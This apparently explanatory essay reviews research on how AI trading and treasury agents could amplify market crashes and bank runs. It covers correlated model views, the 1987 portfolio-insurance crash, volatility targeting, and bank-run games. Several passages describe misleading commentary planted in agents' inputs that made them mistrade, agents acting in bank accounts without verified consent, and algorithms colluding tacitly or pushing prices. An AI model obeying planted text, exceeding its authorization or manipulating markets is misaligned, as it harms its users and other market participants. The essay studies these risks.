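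Weak models may also answer less consistently from one run to the next. Averaging five runs removes only some of that randomness, and the rest lowers a model's measured correlation with every other model. Part of the link between capability and correlation could therefore reflect steadier answers rather than more similar reasoning.

Mixing models seems to help, judging by the paper's own numbers. Thousands of agents using the same model and shown the same information share that model's average response, so their variance floor would be close to the single-model variance of 0.021. Spreading them over many models would roughly halve the floor, to 0.010, whereas the variance would cancel completely if the agents were independent.

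Ross and colleagues removed only the response to the price gap when measuring "non-corrective" correlation, so any shared reaction to trends or analysts counts towards it. If an analyst's view contains real information, agents that all act on it may be improving the price. The regressions also don't show that the floor is higher for better models, because the floor depends on both ρ and σ², and better reasoning could shrink σ² while ρ rises.

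Larger studies of model errors outside trading support the general pattern. A 2025 study by Kim and colleagues, cited by Ross and colleagues, compared more than 350 language models and found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models picking wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Another 2025 study, by Goel and colleagues, found that this agreement increases as models become more capable. However, Kim and colleagues attribute much of the agreement to shared architectures, so their explanation puts more weight on how companies build their models than the explanation from the seven-model experiment.

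There is much less evidence about actual trading decisions. The closest comparison is Wang and Saxena's fake-headline test. Three models and one alarming headline are too few to estimate a correlation, but the unanimous selling is what we would expect if a large component of the decisions were common to the whole population.

It is not yet clear why models from rival companies respond alike. Ross and colleagues suggest two explanations but test neither. Training on overlapping data may lead capable models to pick out the same features of the world, or companies may make their models more alike by tuning them towards the answers people prefer.

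### Accurate agents, then misled agents

Similar behaviour is dangerous only if it pushes prices the wrong way. Ross and colleagues therefore put agents in a simulated market for one asset, whose fundamental value starts at 100, jumps to 120 after a third of the 100 rounds and drops to 90 after two-thirds. Each agent sees current and recent prices, its own cash and shares, and a slightly noisy estimate of the fundamental value, then decides whether to buy, sell or hold, and how much to trade. A market maker also takes part, as do noise traders, who buy and sell at random.

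Each simulation used a single model, either Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite. Ross and colleagues replaced more and more of the noise traders with agents and ran each version five times. For all three models, the average gap between price and value fell steadily as the agents' share rose. Agents that agree with each other make prices more accurate when they are right.

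The models differed mainly in how much they traded in response to a given mispricing. For each unit of mispricing, orders rose by about 1.51 units for Gemini, 1.25 for Haiku and 1.15 for Sonnet. With no noise traders left, their average pricing errors were about 1.33, 1.69 and 2.10, respectively. Sonnet had the largest error despite scoring highest of the three on both general capability measures, while Gemini had the smallest error and scored lowest. With only three models, this pattern may be chance.

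The final experiment used the same market but added eight pieces of commentary to what every agent read each round. In one version the commentary was ordinary and mixed, with remarks such as that analysts were concerned or that earnings had beaten expectations. With this commentary, all three models still priced the asset better than noise traders did. In the other version, all eight pieces contained a claim that the displayed estimate of value was 25–30% too high and an instruction to trade on a lower one.

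The misleading commentary reversed the benefit. When agents made up the whole market, the average pricing error was five to seven times that of a market with only noise traders. When the true value jumped to 120 and the price was near 100, an agent that accepted the true value would buy. An agent that believed the commentary would put the value somewhere between 84 and 96, depending on how it did the sum, and would sell. Under the mixed commentary, every order the agents placed moved the price towards value. Under the misleading commentary, 68% of Gemini's orders did, 54% of Haiku's and 42% of Sonnet's, the last being below the 50% expected by chance.

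This experiment demonstrates the danger most clearly, but it is also the most contrived of the three. The commentary contained instructions on what to believe and what to trade on, and no source contradicted it. The test therefore measures how far models obey repeated instructions in what they read as much as how far they reason alike. Nobody in the market held a different view of value, so no one was ready to buy what the agents sold too cheaply. In a real market, a false report like the one about the small company's accounts would usually meet denials and sceptical buyers within hours.

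Ross and colleagues ran the commentary experiment only three times for each condition. Each simulation used one asset and one model, so none tested whether a mixture of models would better resist the false commentary. They varied the proportion of agents but not the total number, and they acknowledge that the effect of population size still needs testing. The claim that more agents cannot dilute the risk therefore rests on the formula and the 64 scenarios, not on the simulated market. The agents had no debts or lenders, so the simulations show persistently wrong prices rather than the cascades that forced selling produces.

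Robinhood does not offer its customers any of the models on their list for its in-app agents. Newer models may be harder to mislead with crude commentary, but they may also be more alike. The experiments cannot show which effect is larger.

### Why agents can look different until a crisis

A supervisor might try to check for this danger by comparing agents' past forecasts or trades. Qiu and Han (2026), in *Representation Homogeneity and Systemic Instability in AI-Dominated Financial Markets*, argue that such records can mislead. They distinguish an agent's representation, which is the set of features it computes from raw data, from its forecast, which is a weighted sum of those features. Two agents can share all their features but weight them differently, and so make different forecasts.

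Suppose agents A and B both reduce the market to a score for the recent trend and a score for how alarming the news is. A expects trends to continue, so it gives the trend score a weight of +1. B expects trends to reverse, so it gives the trend score a weight of −1. Both give the alarm score a weight of −3. On a quiet day after a rise, the trend score is 1 and the alarm score is 0. A forecasts a return of +1%, B forecasts −1%, and A buys from B. On a later day, the trend is flat and the alarm score is 3. Both agents forecast −9% and sell.

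A and B would disagree every time in a record of quiet days. Stress days are rare, so they hardly change a measure of disagreement averaged over all days. Two agents that run on the same language model with different instructions resemble A and B, because the model supplies the features while the instructions and memory affect the weights. An agent with different features might not have scored the news for alarm. It might instead have estimated the effect on earnings, decided that the price already reflected the damage, and bought.

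Qiu and Han support the distinction with an inequality. The difference between two agents' forecasts can be no larger than:

(difference in weights × size of features) + (size of weights × difference in features)

When agents share the same features, the part after the plus sign is zero, so they have less room to disagree. But the part before it remains, and it can grow on a stressful day because the features are larger. If B had given the alarm score a weight of +3, as a bargain hunter might, it would have forecast +9% while A forecast −9%. Shared features therefore make convergence in a crisis possible, but agents must also put similar weights on the features that become important in the crisis.

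The draft by Qiu and Han proposes a simulation but reports no results from it. The simulation would compare two groups of agents whose forecasts differ by about the same amount, one with similar representations and the other with diverse ones, through a calm period and then a series of large shocks. Qiu and Han hypothesize that the groups will behave alike in the calm period and that the group with similar representations will sell together during the shocks. They also expect the danger to appear before representations become identical. This is also a hypothesis, although the draft's policy section calls it a finding.

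The 64 scenarios that Ross and colleagues used vary volatility and analysts' views, so they could provide a first test. So far, they have reported each pair's correlation only across all the scenarios together. If the correlation is much higher in the volatile scenarios than in the calm ones, 0.48 understates how alike the models would be in a crisis.

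## The case that shared selling rules matter more than shared models

Investors with quite different views can still sell on the same day if their software cuts risk by the same rule. Critics of such rules can cite a real crash as evidence, which critics of shared AI models cannot yet do.

### Portfolio insurance in October 1987

Portfolio insurance was a trading rule that pension funds and other institutions bought from specialist firms in the 1980s. It was meant to let a fund gain when share prices rose while limiting its loss when they fell. A computer model calculated how much of the fund should be in shares at each level of the market. As the market fell, the firm moved the fund from shares into cash.

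A simplified version of the rule shows how much selling this took. Suppose a fund with $100 million aims never to fall below $80 million. It puts four times the $20 million gap, or $80 million, into shares and keeps the rest in cash. If shares fall 10%, it has $72 million of shares and $92 million in all, so the gap is $12 million. The fund must then sell $24 million of shares to bring its holding down to four times the new gap, or $48 million. It has no debt, but it sells $3 of shares for each dollar it loses, as much as a fund that sells after every loss to return to leverage of 4.

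The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), which investigated the 1987 crash for the US government, found that a typical portfolio insurance rule required selling more than 20% of a portfolio after the market fell 10%. By October 1987, portfolio insurance covered $60–90 billion, more than four times the amount at the start of the year.

Stock prices began to fall on Wednesday 14 October 1987, after the government reported a large trade deficit and members of Congress proposed to end tax benefits for takeovers. By Friday's close the market was down about 10%. Portfolio insurers' rules then required at least $12 billion of sales, but the insurers had sold less than $4 billion, so they started the next week with a backlog. Over the weekend one adviser told a client to sell 70% of its remaining shares.

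On Monday 19 October the Dow Jones index fell 22.6%. Portfolio insurers sold $4 billion of index futures, contracts whose value follows a share index. These sales made up over 40% of the day's futures trading, excluding trades by the exchange's own floor traders. Other traders bought the cheap futures and sold the underlying shares, which spread the fall to the stock exchange. Three insurers also sold almost $2 billion of shares directly. Even so, the insurers sold only a small fraction of what their formulas required.

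### How much of the crash the rule explains

The portfolio insurers sold $13.75 billion of futures and shares over four days, according to *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes* (Kyle and Obizhaeva, 2023). That was 0.63% of the value of the shares on the New York Stock Exchange. Many economists assumed that selling 1% of a company's shares lowers the price by at most 1%. On that assumption, the insurers' sales would have lowered the market by at most 0.63%, but it fell 32%. In 1988, Leland and Rubinstein, two economists closely associated with portfolio insurance, asked how selling one share in 500 could lower the market by 20%.

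The square-root rule gives a similar estimate. The insurers sold the equivalent of about 67% of a day's combined trading volume in futures and shares, and the market typically moved 1.35% a day, so the rule predicts a fall of about 1.1%.

Kyle and Obizhaeva argue that such estimates go wrong when economists apply them to the whole market instead of single shares. In their formula, selling a given fraction of a day's volume moves the price further in a bigger market, roughly in proportion to the cube root of the money traded. They calculate that selling 5% of one day's volume in index futures is like selling 5% of a single share's daily volume on each of 225 days. For the 1987 crash, the formula gives a fall of 16.8%, or as little as 11.9% with volume and volatility from a longer period. They suggest that bad news and the breakdown of trading between the futures and stock exchanges may explain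 the rest of the fall.

Their formula has an uneven record in other crashes. It predicts a 46% fall for 1929, when prices fell 25%, and a 0.6% fall for the flash crash of May 2010, when prices fell about 5% and recovered within minutes. Kyle also worked on the staff of the task force that made portfolio insurance central to its explanation of the 1987 crash. The estimate that the rule caused half of that crash is therefore plausible but uncertain.

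Investors also learn from prices, which could make a small amount of selling more harmful. In the model in *Market Liquidity, Hedging, and Crashes* (Gennotte and Leland, 1990), investors form their expectations partly from prices, and a crash can occur with relatively little formula-driven selling. An investor who sees prices fall and cannot tell whether a formula or bad news caused it may decide not to buy.

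Shiller (1988), in *Portfolio Insurance and Other Investor Fashions*, doubted that portfolio insurance formulas had changed behaviour much, because he thought many of their users would have sold anyway. In his survey after the 1987 crash, 5.5% of institutions said they used portfolio insurance, while 10.2% of institutions and 10.1% of wealthy individuals had some policy of selling after losses. He gave more weight to investors' state of mind, since about a third of individuals and half of institutions had been thinking or talking about the 1929 crash in the days before the 1987 one.

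Shiller's objection is a reason to doubt that the formulas caused the crash, but it also implies that the danger of selling after price falls is more widespread. Black observed in 1988 that mutual funds were also among the large sellers on 19 October, because their shareholders were withdrawing money as prices fell.

### Identical risk limits and volatility targets

A rule can force an investor to sell even if it has lost nothing. Many banks limit their value at risk, which is the loss they expect to exceed on only, say, one day in a hundred. Suppose a bank sets the limit at $5 million and its shares typically move 1% a day. If returns follow a bell curve, the one-in-a-hundred loss is about 2.3% of the holding, so the bank can own up to $215 million of shares. If the typical move doubles to 2%, it can own only $107 million, and a bank that held the maximum has to sell half. Every bank with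 the same limit and the same data has to sell at the same time. Their sales make prices more volatile, which further reduces the amount they can own.

*The impact of risk regulation on price dynamics* (Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand, 2004) simulates a market with and without a value-at-risk limit. With the limit, prices were lower on average and more volatile, especially in a crisis. *Asset Price Dynamics with Value-at-Risk Constrained Traders* (Zigrand, Danielsson and Shin, 2001) finds deeper and longer price troughs when such limits are widespread. *Endogenous Extreme Events and the Dual Role of Prices* (Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand, 2011) argues that risk rules can turn ordinary shocks into extreme price moves by making traders act together.

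Other theorists reach a less definite result. Leippold, Trojani and Vanini (2006), in *Equilibrium impact of value-at-risk regulation*, model banks that anticipate a value-at-risk limit and adjust their holdings in advance, and find that the limit can either raise or lower the volatility of share prices.

Volatility-targeting funds choose to follow a similar rule. They buy, often with borrowed money, when markets are calm, and sell when volatility rises. *Volatility-targeting strategies and the market sell-off* (Vassallo, Hermans and Kostka, 2020) estimates what a strict version of the rule would have done in March 2020. The hypothetical fund aimed for volatility of 8% a year from a mix of shares, government bonds and two kinds of corporate bond. It had borrowed heavily while markets were calm, and when volatility rose it had to sell assets worth nearly 225% of its own capital. It ended with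 almost 25% of that capital in cash. The sales included its government bonds, which investors usually count on to hold their value in a crisis.

Vassallo and colleagues could not estimate how much real funds added to the fall, because nobody has good data on the funds' size, borrowing or exact rules. The usual estimate of up to $2 trillion in such strategies goes back to a newspaper article from 2017. Kerry, Lewrick and Schmieder (2025) point out that lenders' demands for collateral also forced sales in March 2020. This makes it harder to isolate the effect of the funds' rules.

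How much these funds can sell depends on how much they bought during the preceding calm. Metrobank's *Faltering US stocks rally could see volatility-control funds turn sellers* describes them buying steadily from mid-June 2022, as the S&P 500 rose 17.4%, until an 8% fall brought them close to selling. BloombergQuint's *Bigger Stock Swings Put Volatility-Targeting Quants on Notice* describes a sell-off in which the funds held less than half of what they had managed at the start of the year, so they had less to sell.

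### Kohli's simulated market

Kohli puts these rules into software that manages ordinary people's savings. In a typical run, agents for 3,000 clients trade shares in 20 large US companies over five years, with the same steps each simulated day.

Each agent first forms a view of every share's return. Part of the view is common to all AI models, part is specific to the agent's model provider and part to the client. Kohli sets the client's part at 40% of the variance and the common part at 48% of the remainder. The agent also expects recent returns to continue to some extent.

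If the client talks to the agent that day, the agent updates its target holdings to fit its views. The chance of a conversation is 10% after a day with no market move, 25% after a typical move and 55% after a move three times that size.

Every agent then runs its daily risk check. Half the agents have a volatility target. For a client whose long-term plan is 60% in shares, the target is 12% a year, so if the portfolio's measured volatility reaches 24%, the agent halves the holding. Three in ten have a loss limit. They halve the holding when the client is down more than 15% from the peak and restore it once that loss has shrunk by half.

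The agents place the resulting orders the same day, and prices respond according to the square-root rule. Kohli applies the rule to all the selling that the market has not yet absorbed, an amount that decays by 5% a day. The price impact is proportional to a share's typical daily move, so the same sale lowers the price twice as far once volatility has doubled.

A fall in prices leads to further falls by raising measured volatility, which triggers more selling at the next day's risk checks and makes each sale move the price further.

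### More agents, more tail selling

Kohli measures the damage by how far the agents' own trading lowers the share index over five days in the worst 1% of cases. The drop is 62 basis points (0.62%) when agents manage 1% of the market, 141 at 5% and 216 at 15%. Under the square-root rule, the drop grows only about three and a half times when the agents' share of the market grows fifteen times.

Ordinary statistics barely register the effect. The index's volatility is 19.5% a year without agents and 19.7% when they manage 15% of the market.

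Kohli also ran the conventional robo-adviser with identical views. It checks risk only at its staggered monthly reviews and ignores how often clients get in touch. Agents caused 1.47 to 1.90 times as much tail selling as this robo-adviser, depending on their share of the market. At 5% of the market the ratio was 1.82, with a margin of error of 0.79, so the true ratio could be barely above 1 or well over 2. The two differ in how often they check risk, how fast they trade and how they respond to clients, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of these differences.

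Concentration among model providers had no such effect. With the consumer market shares that Kohli uses, the average correlation between two agents' views is 0.6 × (0.48 + 0.52 × 0.66), or about 0.49. However many agents there are, their views then count as only about two independent ones. The number of independent views is 2.7 with firms' market shares and 3.5 if clients are spread evenly across very many providers. Yet tail selling did not rise as Kohli moved from fully independent views to a single provider. Among agents that acted strongly on their views, it fell from 205 basis points to 144.

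### Why models with one asset give a different answer

In a simulated market with one stock and cash, such as the one Ross and colleagues built, an agent that rates the stock poorly can only sell it for cash. If all the agents rate it poorly, the whole market falls.

In a market with many shares, an agent that sells one can buy another. Suppose thousands of agents on the same model come to prefer share A to share B, so they sell $10 million of B and buy $10 million of A. B falls and A rises, but the index hardly moves. If a risk check makes the same agents cut their exposure by $20 million instead, they sell $10 million of each share, and both prices fall.

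This explains why shared views need not cause market-wide selling. Concentration would reduce it because of the square-root rule. Suppose both shares typically move 1% a day, and the agents' preference has left outstanding purchases of A and outstanding sales of B, each worth a quarter of a day's volume. A then stands 0.5% above fundamental value and B 0.5% below. If risk checks now trigger sales of 9% of a day's volume in each share, A's premium shrinks to 0.4% and B's discount grows to about 0.58%, so the index falls by only 0.09%. Without the earlier trades, the same sales would lower both shares, and the index, by 0.3%.

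When Kohli replaced the square-root price-impact rule with a proportional one, the benefit from concentration shrank until he could not distinguish it from zero. That benefit is therefore best treated as a product of the assumed price impact. Concentration did not increase market-wide selling under either rule.

Kohli separates market-wide selling from crowding, in which many agents pile into or out of the same few shares. When he made agents act more strongly on their views, the large five-day moves they caused in single shares grew from 390 to 485 basis points, while market-wide tail selling stayed about the same, at 195 and 186. The false report about the small company in the opening case is an example of crowding, so Kohli's result on market-wide selling is no reason to worry less about it. The 20 shares he used are also in large companies, and the same orders would move a small company's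 price further.

Kohli's own test only weakly supports his conclusion that shared models cause the crowding. Spreading clients more evenly over providers changed crowding by at most 5%, about the margin of error. One reason may be that all providers in his simulation share almost half of the model-based part of each view. Provider concentration did matter when a single provider's models failed.

### Replaying past crises

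To see what agents might have added to real crises, Kohli fed the actual daily returns of his 20 shares into the model as if they were changes in fundamental value. He then added agents managing up to 10% of the market.

| Episode | Fall without agents | Change in the fall with agents at 10% | Largest fall caused by agents during the episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998, collapse of the hedge fund LTCM | 25.3% | 2.5 points deeper | 5.6% |
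| 2000–01, dot-com crash | 26.3% | 1.1 points deeper | 3.5% |
| 2008, financial crisis | 67.8% | 1.5 points shallower | 6.0% |
| 2011, euro crisis | 18.8% | 1.8 points deeper | 3.4% |
| 2018, volatility shocks | 23.2% | 0.9 points deeper | 3.1% |
| 2020, COVID-19 | 39.7% | 8.6 points deeper | 9.4% |
| 2022, bear market | 17.8% | 0.2 points shallower | 2.1% |

The agents did the most harm in 2020, when they added 858 basis points to a fast fall. In 2008 and 2022 they sold early and bought back as volatility eased, before prices reached their lowest point. They made those declines steeper along the way but did not deepen the troughs. The changes for 2018 and 2022 are smaller than their margins of error.

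The replays treat every past price move as news about fundamental value, but the real fall in March 2020 already included selling by volatility-targeting funds and by investors whose lenders wanted more collateral. The 858 basis points are therefore an estimate of what another layer of similar rules would have added to the fall. That layer would also be very large, since even 1% of the US stock market is several hundred billion dollars, more than a thousand times what agents hold at Robinhood.

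### How much weight the simulation can bear

Kohli is an independent researcher and the paper's only author. He has published his code and raw results, so others can check them. The three figures for adoption make the level of tail selling look more stable than it is. With agents at 5% of the market and the same settings, tail selling was 141 basis points in one experiment and 195 in another. That gap is equal to most of the difference between 5% and 15% adoption. He ran each experiment on only three or four random histories, so the comparisons between paired runs are more reliable than the levels.

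The assumption about how markets absorb selling matters even more. In the main version, Kohli found no level of adoption at which cascades stopped limiting themselves. He then let price impact grow by up to three times when markets were volatile, as it might if market makers withdrew. One of the three simulated markets collapsed, with prices drifting from fundamental value without limit. The square-root rule may also understate the impact of market-wide selling, since it accounts for only about one percentage point of the 32% fall in 1987.

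The agents in the simulation are formulas standing in for language models. Kohli assumed that their views are 48% shared across providers, a figure taken from Ross and colleagues' test of seven models. An error in that figure would change the count of two independent views, but it would probably have little effect on market-wide selling, which hardly responded to concentration.

The kind of view matters more. The simulated agents mostly compare one share with another, but a language model that reads about a war or a banking panic might decide that all shares are too risky. Every agent on that model could then sell everything, even without a risk overlay. When Kohli gave agents on every provider the same pessimistic misreading, the index fell by about 1.2%. His result therefore depends on how often AI models take the same view of the whole market. The tests by Ross and colleagues cannot show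 how often this happens because each scenario had only one asset.

No one has measured how many agents have risk overlays. Kohli assumes that half have volatility targets and three in ten have loss limits. Tail selling was about 190 basis points with these proportions and 283 when every agent had an overlay. His tests of remedies also suggest that shared rules matter more than shared models, because varying the rules between clients reduced tail selling and adding providers did not. But a shared model could lead clients to the same rule, for example if they all asked it where to set their loss limit.

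The simulation also has no traders who anticipate the selling. Kohli acknowledges that such traders could cushion the falls or deepen them by selling first. In 1987, some hedge funds, pension funds and investment banks knew how portfolio insurance worked and could see that the insurers had fallen behind on their sales. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms found that these institutions sold ahead of the insurers, hoping to buy back at lower prices. On Thursday 15 October, seven of them sold just over $800 million of shares, 9% of the exchange's volume. The following Tuesday, investors who thought shares had become cheap and traders closing out bets on a fall helped lift the Dow by almost 200 points in the first hour. Renewed selling by portfolio insurers and other traders then ended the rally.

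## The case that agents run because they expect others to run

In 1987, some institutions sold ahead of the portfolio insurers because they expected the insurers to sell. Trading agents and treasury agents could anticipate each other in the same way. When leaving a fund or a bank becomes more attractive as others leave, which economists call strategic complementarity, an agent may leave only because it expects others to. This can cause a run without bad news, debts or a shared selling rule.

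### A run on a healthy fund

*Ex Machina* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) studies such runs with a model of a small mutual fund in which 50 people have each invested $100. Twenty never look at their accounts, and the other 30 decide today whether to leave. Anyone who leaves gets $100, but the fund's assets are hard to sell, so it has to give up $125 of them to raise each $100. The remaining assets then grow by 20%, and the investors who stayed share them equally.

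| Other investors who leave | Assets left today | Investors left | Payout to each one who stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $5,000 | 50 | $120 |
| 10 | $3,750 | 40 | $112.50 |
| 20 | $2,500 | 30 | $100 |
| 29 | $1,375 | 21 | $78.57 |

An investor should stay if they expect nobody else to leave, because $120 is more than $100, but should leave if they expect the other 29 to leave. Either expectation comes true if all 30 hold it. In the run, the 30 get $100 each instead of $120, and the 20 who never looked get $75 each. Yet none of the 30 could have done better by being the only one to stay.

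If the assets will lose value, every agent should leave whatever the others do. If the assets will grow by more than about 53%, staying is better even when the other 29 leave. For any growth in between, each agent does best by doing what all the others do. That range is wide because the assets are so hard to sell. If the fund gave up only $105 of assets to raise $100, the range would end at growth of about 7%, and if selling cost nothing, there would be no range.

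If each investor has a slightly wrong private estimate of how much the assets will grow, instead of knowing exactly, theory predicts a single outcome, in which each investor leaves if their estimate falls below a cutoff. An investor exactly at the cutoff considers every number of other departures, from 0 to 29, equally likely. With the numbers above, the cutoff is about 14% growth, so a fund whose assets are about to grow by 10% suffers a run, although everyone would be better off if they all stayed.

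### Why AI could make the switch sudden

Danielsson and Uthemann (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Financial Crises*, use this kind of theory to argue that AI will make crises faster and more severe. They start from the premise that financial firms seek profit on most days but put survival first in a crisis. Suppose a firm with $100 in the fund will fail if it ends up with less than $95. It is 90% sure that the others will stay, so staying is worth about $116 on average. It leaves anyway, because staying carries a 10% chance of getting $79 and failing. Other firms can work this out, which gives them a reason to leave as well.

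AI systems may also estimate the state of a fund more precisely than people do. If investors' estimates of the final payout are wrong by up to $10 either way, investors leave gradually as the true figure falls from about $124 to $104. If the estimates are wrong by at most $2, the fund goes from no departures to a full run as the true figure falls from $116 to $112, which would give managers much less warning.

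The outcome was predictable because the systems' estimates differed, and common data removes those differences. When every system reads the same feed and reaches the same estimate, staying and running can both be equilibria again, and the outcome depends on what each system expects the others to do. Danielsson and Uthemann worry that systems will learn to anticipate each other and coordinate on running without exchanging messages.

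Speed matters because a central bank needs time to lend to a fund or bank that is sound but short of cash. Danielsson and Uthemann propose that authorities build their own AI systems, connect them directly to those of financial firms and set up automatic crisis facilities. In their account, the likelihood of a crisis depends on how well authorities engage with AI.

The theory predicts the direction of these effects but not their size. It also assumes that AI systems will behave like the investors in the model, which experiments can test.

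### Learning algorithms that flee too often

Anand and colleagues replaced the 30 active investors with software. They rated the fund's strength from 0.4 to 1, and each $100 left in it became $200 times the rating, before subtracting the cost of any withdrawals. A rating of 0.6 gives the 20% growth in the example. Both outcomes are self-consistent for ratings from 0.5 to about 0.76.

Their first investors used Q-learning, a form of trial-and-error learning. Each algorithm starts with no knowledge of the fund. For each level of the fund's strength, it keeps running estimates of the payouts from staying and from leaving. It usually picks the option with the higher estimate but sometimes picks at random to gather experience. After each choice, it moves the estimate for that option a tenth of the way towards the latest payout. The algorithms made 500,000 decisions in each of 25 training runs.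 Random choices became rarer throughout training and made up less than 1% of decisions by the end.

When the rating fixed the payout, all 30 algorithms left if the rating was below about 0.56 and stayed if it was above. An investor who expected each of the others to decide by coin toss would use the same cutoff. The algorithms ran in only a small part of the range where theory allows runs.

Anand and colleagues then made the rating the probability that the fund doubles the money, with everything lost otherwise. The average payout is the same as before, so in theory investors who care only about the average should not change their behavior. But the algorithms now left at ratings up to about 0.85. At 0.85, staying is worth $170 on average, and $111 even if the other 29 leave.

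The cause is the hot stove effect, named after Mark Twain's remark that a cat burned on a hot stove lid will avoid cold ones too. Each failure takes a tenth off the estimated value of staying. Six failures in a row would lower it from $170 to about $90, below the certain $100 from leaving. Once the other algorithms have gone, two failures in a row are enough to make an algorithm leave. After that, it learns what staying would have paid only through its increasingly rare random choices, so it seldom discovers its mistake.

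Changes to the set-up made the algorithms more or less ready to leave. When all 50 investors could leave and the fund could run out of money, the algorithms left at ratings up to about 0.95. When a failed fund returned $75 instead of nothing, with the average payout unchanged, the cutoff for leaving fell by about 0.2, and the algorithms no longer left when staying was certain to be better on average. At a rating of 0.8, the algorithms first learned to stay but later drifted back to leaving, and slower learning only delayed this.

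Real investors never get this much practice at runs. An algorithm that made one decision every trading day would need about 2,000 years to make 500,000 decisions. A fund with a 15% chance of losing everything is also unlike the money market funds that hold firms' cash. Firms can train algorithms in a simulator, but then the designer decides how often funds fail and how much investors lose. Ordinary testing before deployment should catch an algorithm that gives up an average of $170 for $100, though a milder version of the same bias would be harder to spot.

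### Language models that disagree with their own copies

For the second experiment, Anand and colleagues used DeepSeek's R1, a language model that writes out its reasoning. They gave each of the 30 investors a separate copy of the same prompt, which included the payout formula. They set the model to vary its answers as little as possible and ran the experiment three times.

All the copies left at ratings below 0.5, and all stayed at ratings above the range where both outcomes are self-consistent. Within that range, some left, and fewer did so as the rating rose. The possibility of total failure made almost no difference, because the model compared average payouts. The model also calculated the break-even number of departures almost perfectly. At a rating of 0.6, for example, it got 20, which matches the table above.

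The copies differed in what they expected of each other. At a rating of 0.55, some expected everyone to see that staying was best for the group, and they stayed. Others expected everyone to play safe, treated both choices as equally likely, or looked only at the worst case, and all of these left. Since the prompts were identical, Anand and colleagues attribute the split to tiny numerical differences between runs of the model. They used another language model to sort the copies' written reasoning into these categories, and that reasoning may be misleading.

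A partial exit does less damage than a run. If 15 of the 30 investors leave when the assets are going to grow by 20%, each one who stays gets $107, still more than the $100 for leaving. Planning is the harder problem for the fund, because if nobody can predict whether five investors or 25 will leave, the manager has to keep more cash or risk selling assets at fire-sale prices.

The copies reasoned more alike when each had private information. Anand and colleagues gave each one its own estimate of the rating, wrong by up to 0.05. In the round they examined, all 30 copies now reasoned that the others would leave below some cutoff, and departures closely matched the theory's predictions. At a true rating of 0.55, 16 left and 14 stayed because their estimates differed. The researchers' later summary of the work, *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), presents private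 estimates like these as a possible remedy for the lack of coordination.

Better coordination does not mean fewer runs, because agents that follow the theory also run when it predicts a run. At a rating of 0.55, the fund would have turned each $100 into $110 if everybody had stayed, but more than half of the active investors left. At slightly lower ratings, the theory predicts that nearly all of them will leave, even though the fund would still have made money if they had stayed.

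The wording of the prompt also changed behaviour. When Anand and colleagues presented the same choice as one between "Action A" and "Action B", without mentioning a fund or investors, fewer copies chose the equivalent of leaving. They suspect that talk of money brings out a caution that models acquire when companies tune them to human preferences. If so, the instructions a bank or broker gives its agents could affect how easily those agents run.

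All these results come from one model, which made a single decision with no history. Real trading agents store their past experiences, as the agent with the altered NVIDIA headline did. An agent that remembers losing money in a failed fund might develop a version of the hot stove effect. Anand and colleagues leave this combination of reasoning and learning to future work.

### Deposits and company cash

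Bank deposits resemble the shares in this fund. A bank pays the first withdrawals from its cash and then has to sell loans and bonds, perhaps at a loss, so it may not have enough left to pay the last depositors. But in the United States, deposit insurance covers up to $250,000 per depositor at each bank. A household's treasury agent therefore usually has no reason to run for safety, while an agent managing a firm's $2 million at one bank has $1.75 million at risk.

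Suppose the firm would lose a tenth of its uninsured money, or $175,000, if a run brought the bank down. If moving the account costs $5,000 in staff time and disrupted payments, leaving is worthwhile if the chance of a run exceeds about 2.9%. If an agent cuts that cost to $500, the threshold drops to about 0.3%. An agent that compares average payouts, as DeepSeek's model did in the fund experiment, would then leave over a faint rumour. Investors who stayed in the fund could gain $20, whereas a firm gains almost nothing by leaving its money in a current account.

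Barr gave the clearest official warning about this in *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence* (2026), his November speech. Customers once had to make transfers themselves, he said, but agents could "instantaneously detect yield differentials or stability signals and autonomously move funds". Runs might then "unfold in minutes", too fast for banks to raise cash in their usual ways or for regulators to step in. Even without agents, customers tried to withdraw $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank in a single day in March 2023.

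Barr also said that major banks had found AI agents trying to act in retail customers' accounts when the banks could not verify that the customers had agreed. He did not say which banks, as Charles (2026) points out in *Fed Governor Warns That AI Can Access Your Bank Account Without Permission*. This shows that some agents already try to use bank accounts, but not how many there are or whether they move much money.

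Barr's two triggers, yields and signs of instability, work differently. *Is an Agentic Bank Run Coming?*, by the investment firm Apollo, is about yields. It suggests that assistants such as Meta's Muse could soon sweep household cash out of checking accounts, which pay 0.1% on average, into accounts paying 3.3% to 5.0%. A household earns the higher rate whether or not its neighbours move, so this is not a run in the sense used here. But a large enough sweep could weaken a bank so much that firms with uninsured deposits had reason to leave.

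The trade press disagrees about how soon this could happen. Crosman (2026), in *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say*, reports that technical hurdles and depositors' inertia stand in the way. Vigna (2026), in *Those sleepy deposits that are 90% of your customers are waking up*, thinks Apollo may be premature, but not by much. Inertia protects banks only while customers decide for themselves whether to move their money. Once a customer has told an agent to find the best rate, the agent can move the money without the customer doing anything more.

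There is little experimental evidence on treasury agents themselves. *Bank Run, Interrupted*, a 2023 paper by Sophia Kazinnik, used generative AI to model deposit withdrawals. But studies of this kind generally use a language model as a stand-in for people, so they don't test what software would do with a firm's real account. Anand and colleagues say their results carry over to bank runs, and the structure of their game supports this. But their investors could earn a large return by staying, so the experiment probably understates how readily a treasury agent would leave a bank.

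### Speculators who lead the crowd

An agent that can predict other investors' trades may also profit by provoking them. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji studied simple learning algorithms that trade on private information about an asset's value. The algorithms earned more than competition would normally allow, without any agreement, communication or intent to collude.

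Slides by Goldstein (2026) describe two ways trading algorithms can end up colluding. They can learn strategies triggered by price moves, which keep each of them from trading too aggressively. When prices are very noisy, they show similar restraint because a learning bias makes them discard strategies too readily. That bias resembles the hot stove effect, which left all the agents worse off in the fund game, but here it raises the algorithms' profits. In both cases the market as a whole does worse, because collusion raises trading costs for others and makes prices less informative.

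Their second study, *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, gives the speculators algorithms that plan ahead. The simulated market also contains trend-followers, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall, and arbitrageurs, who trade against mispricing but have limited capital. The few informed speculators learn to act together, pushing the price away from value and then reversing their trades.

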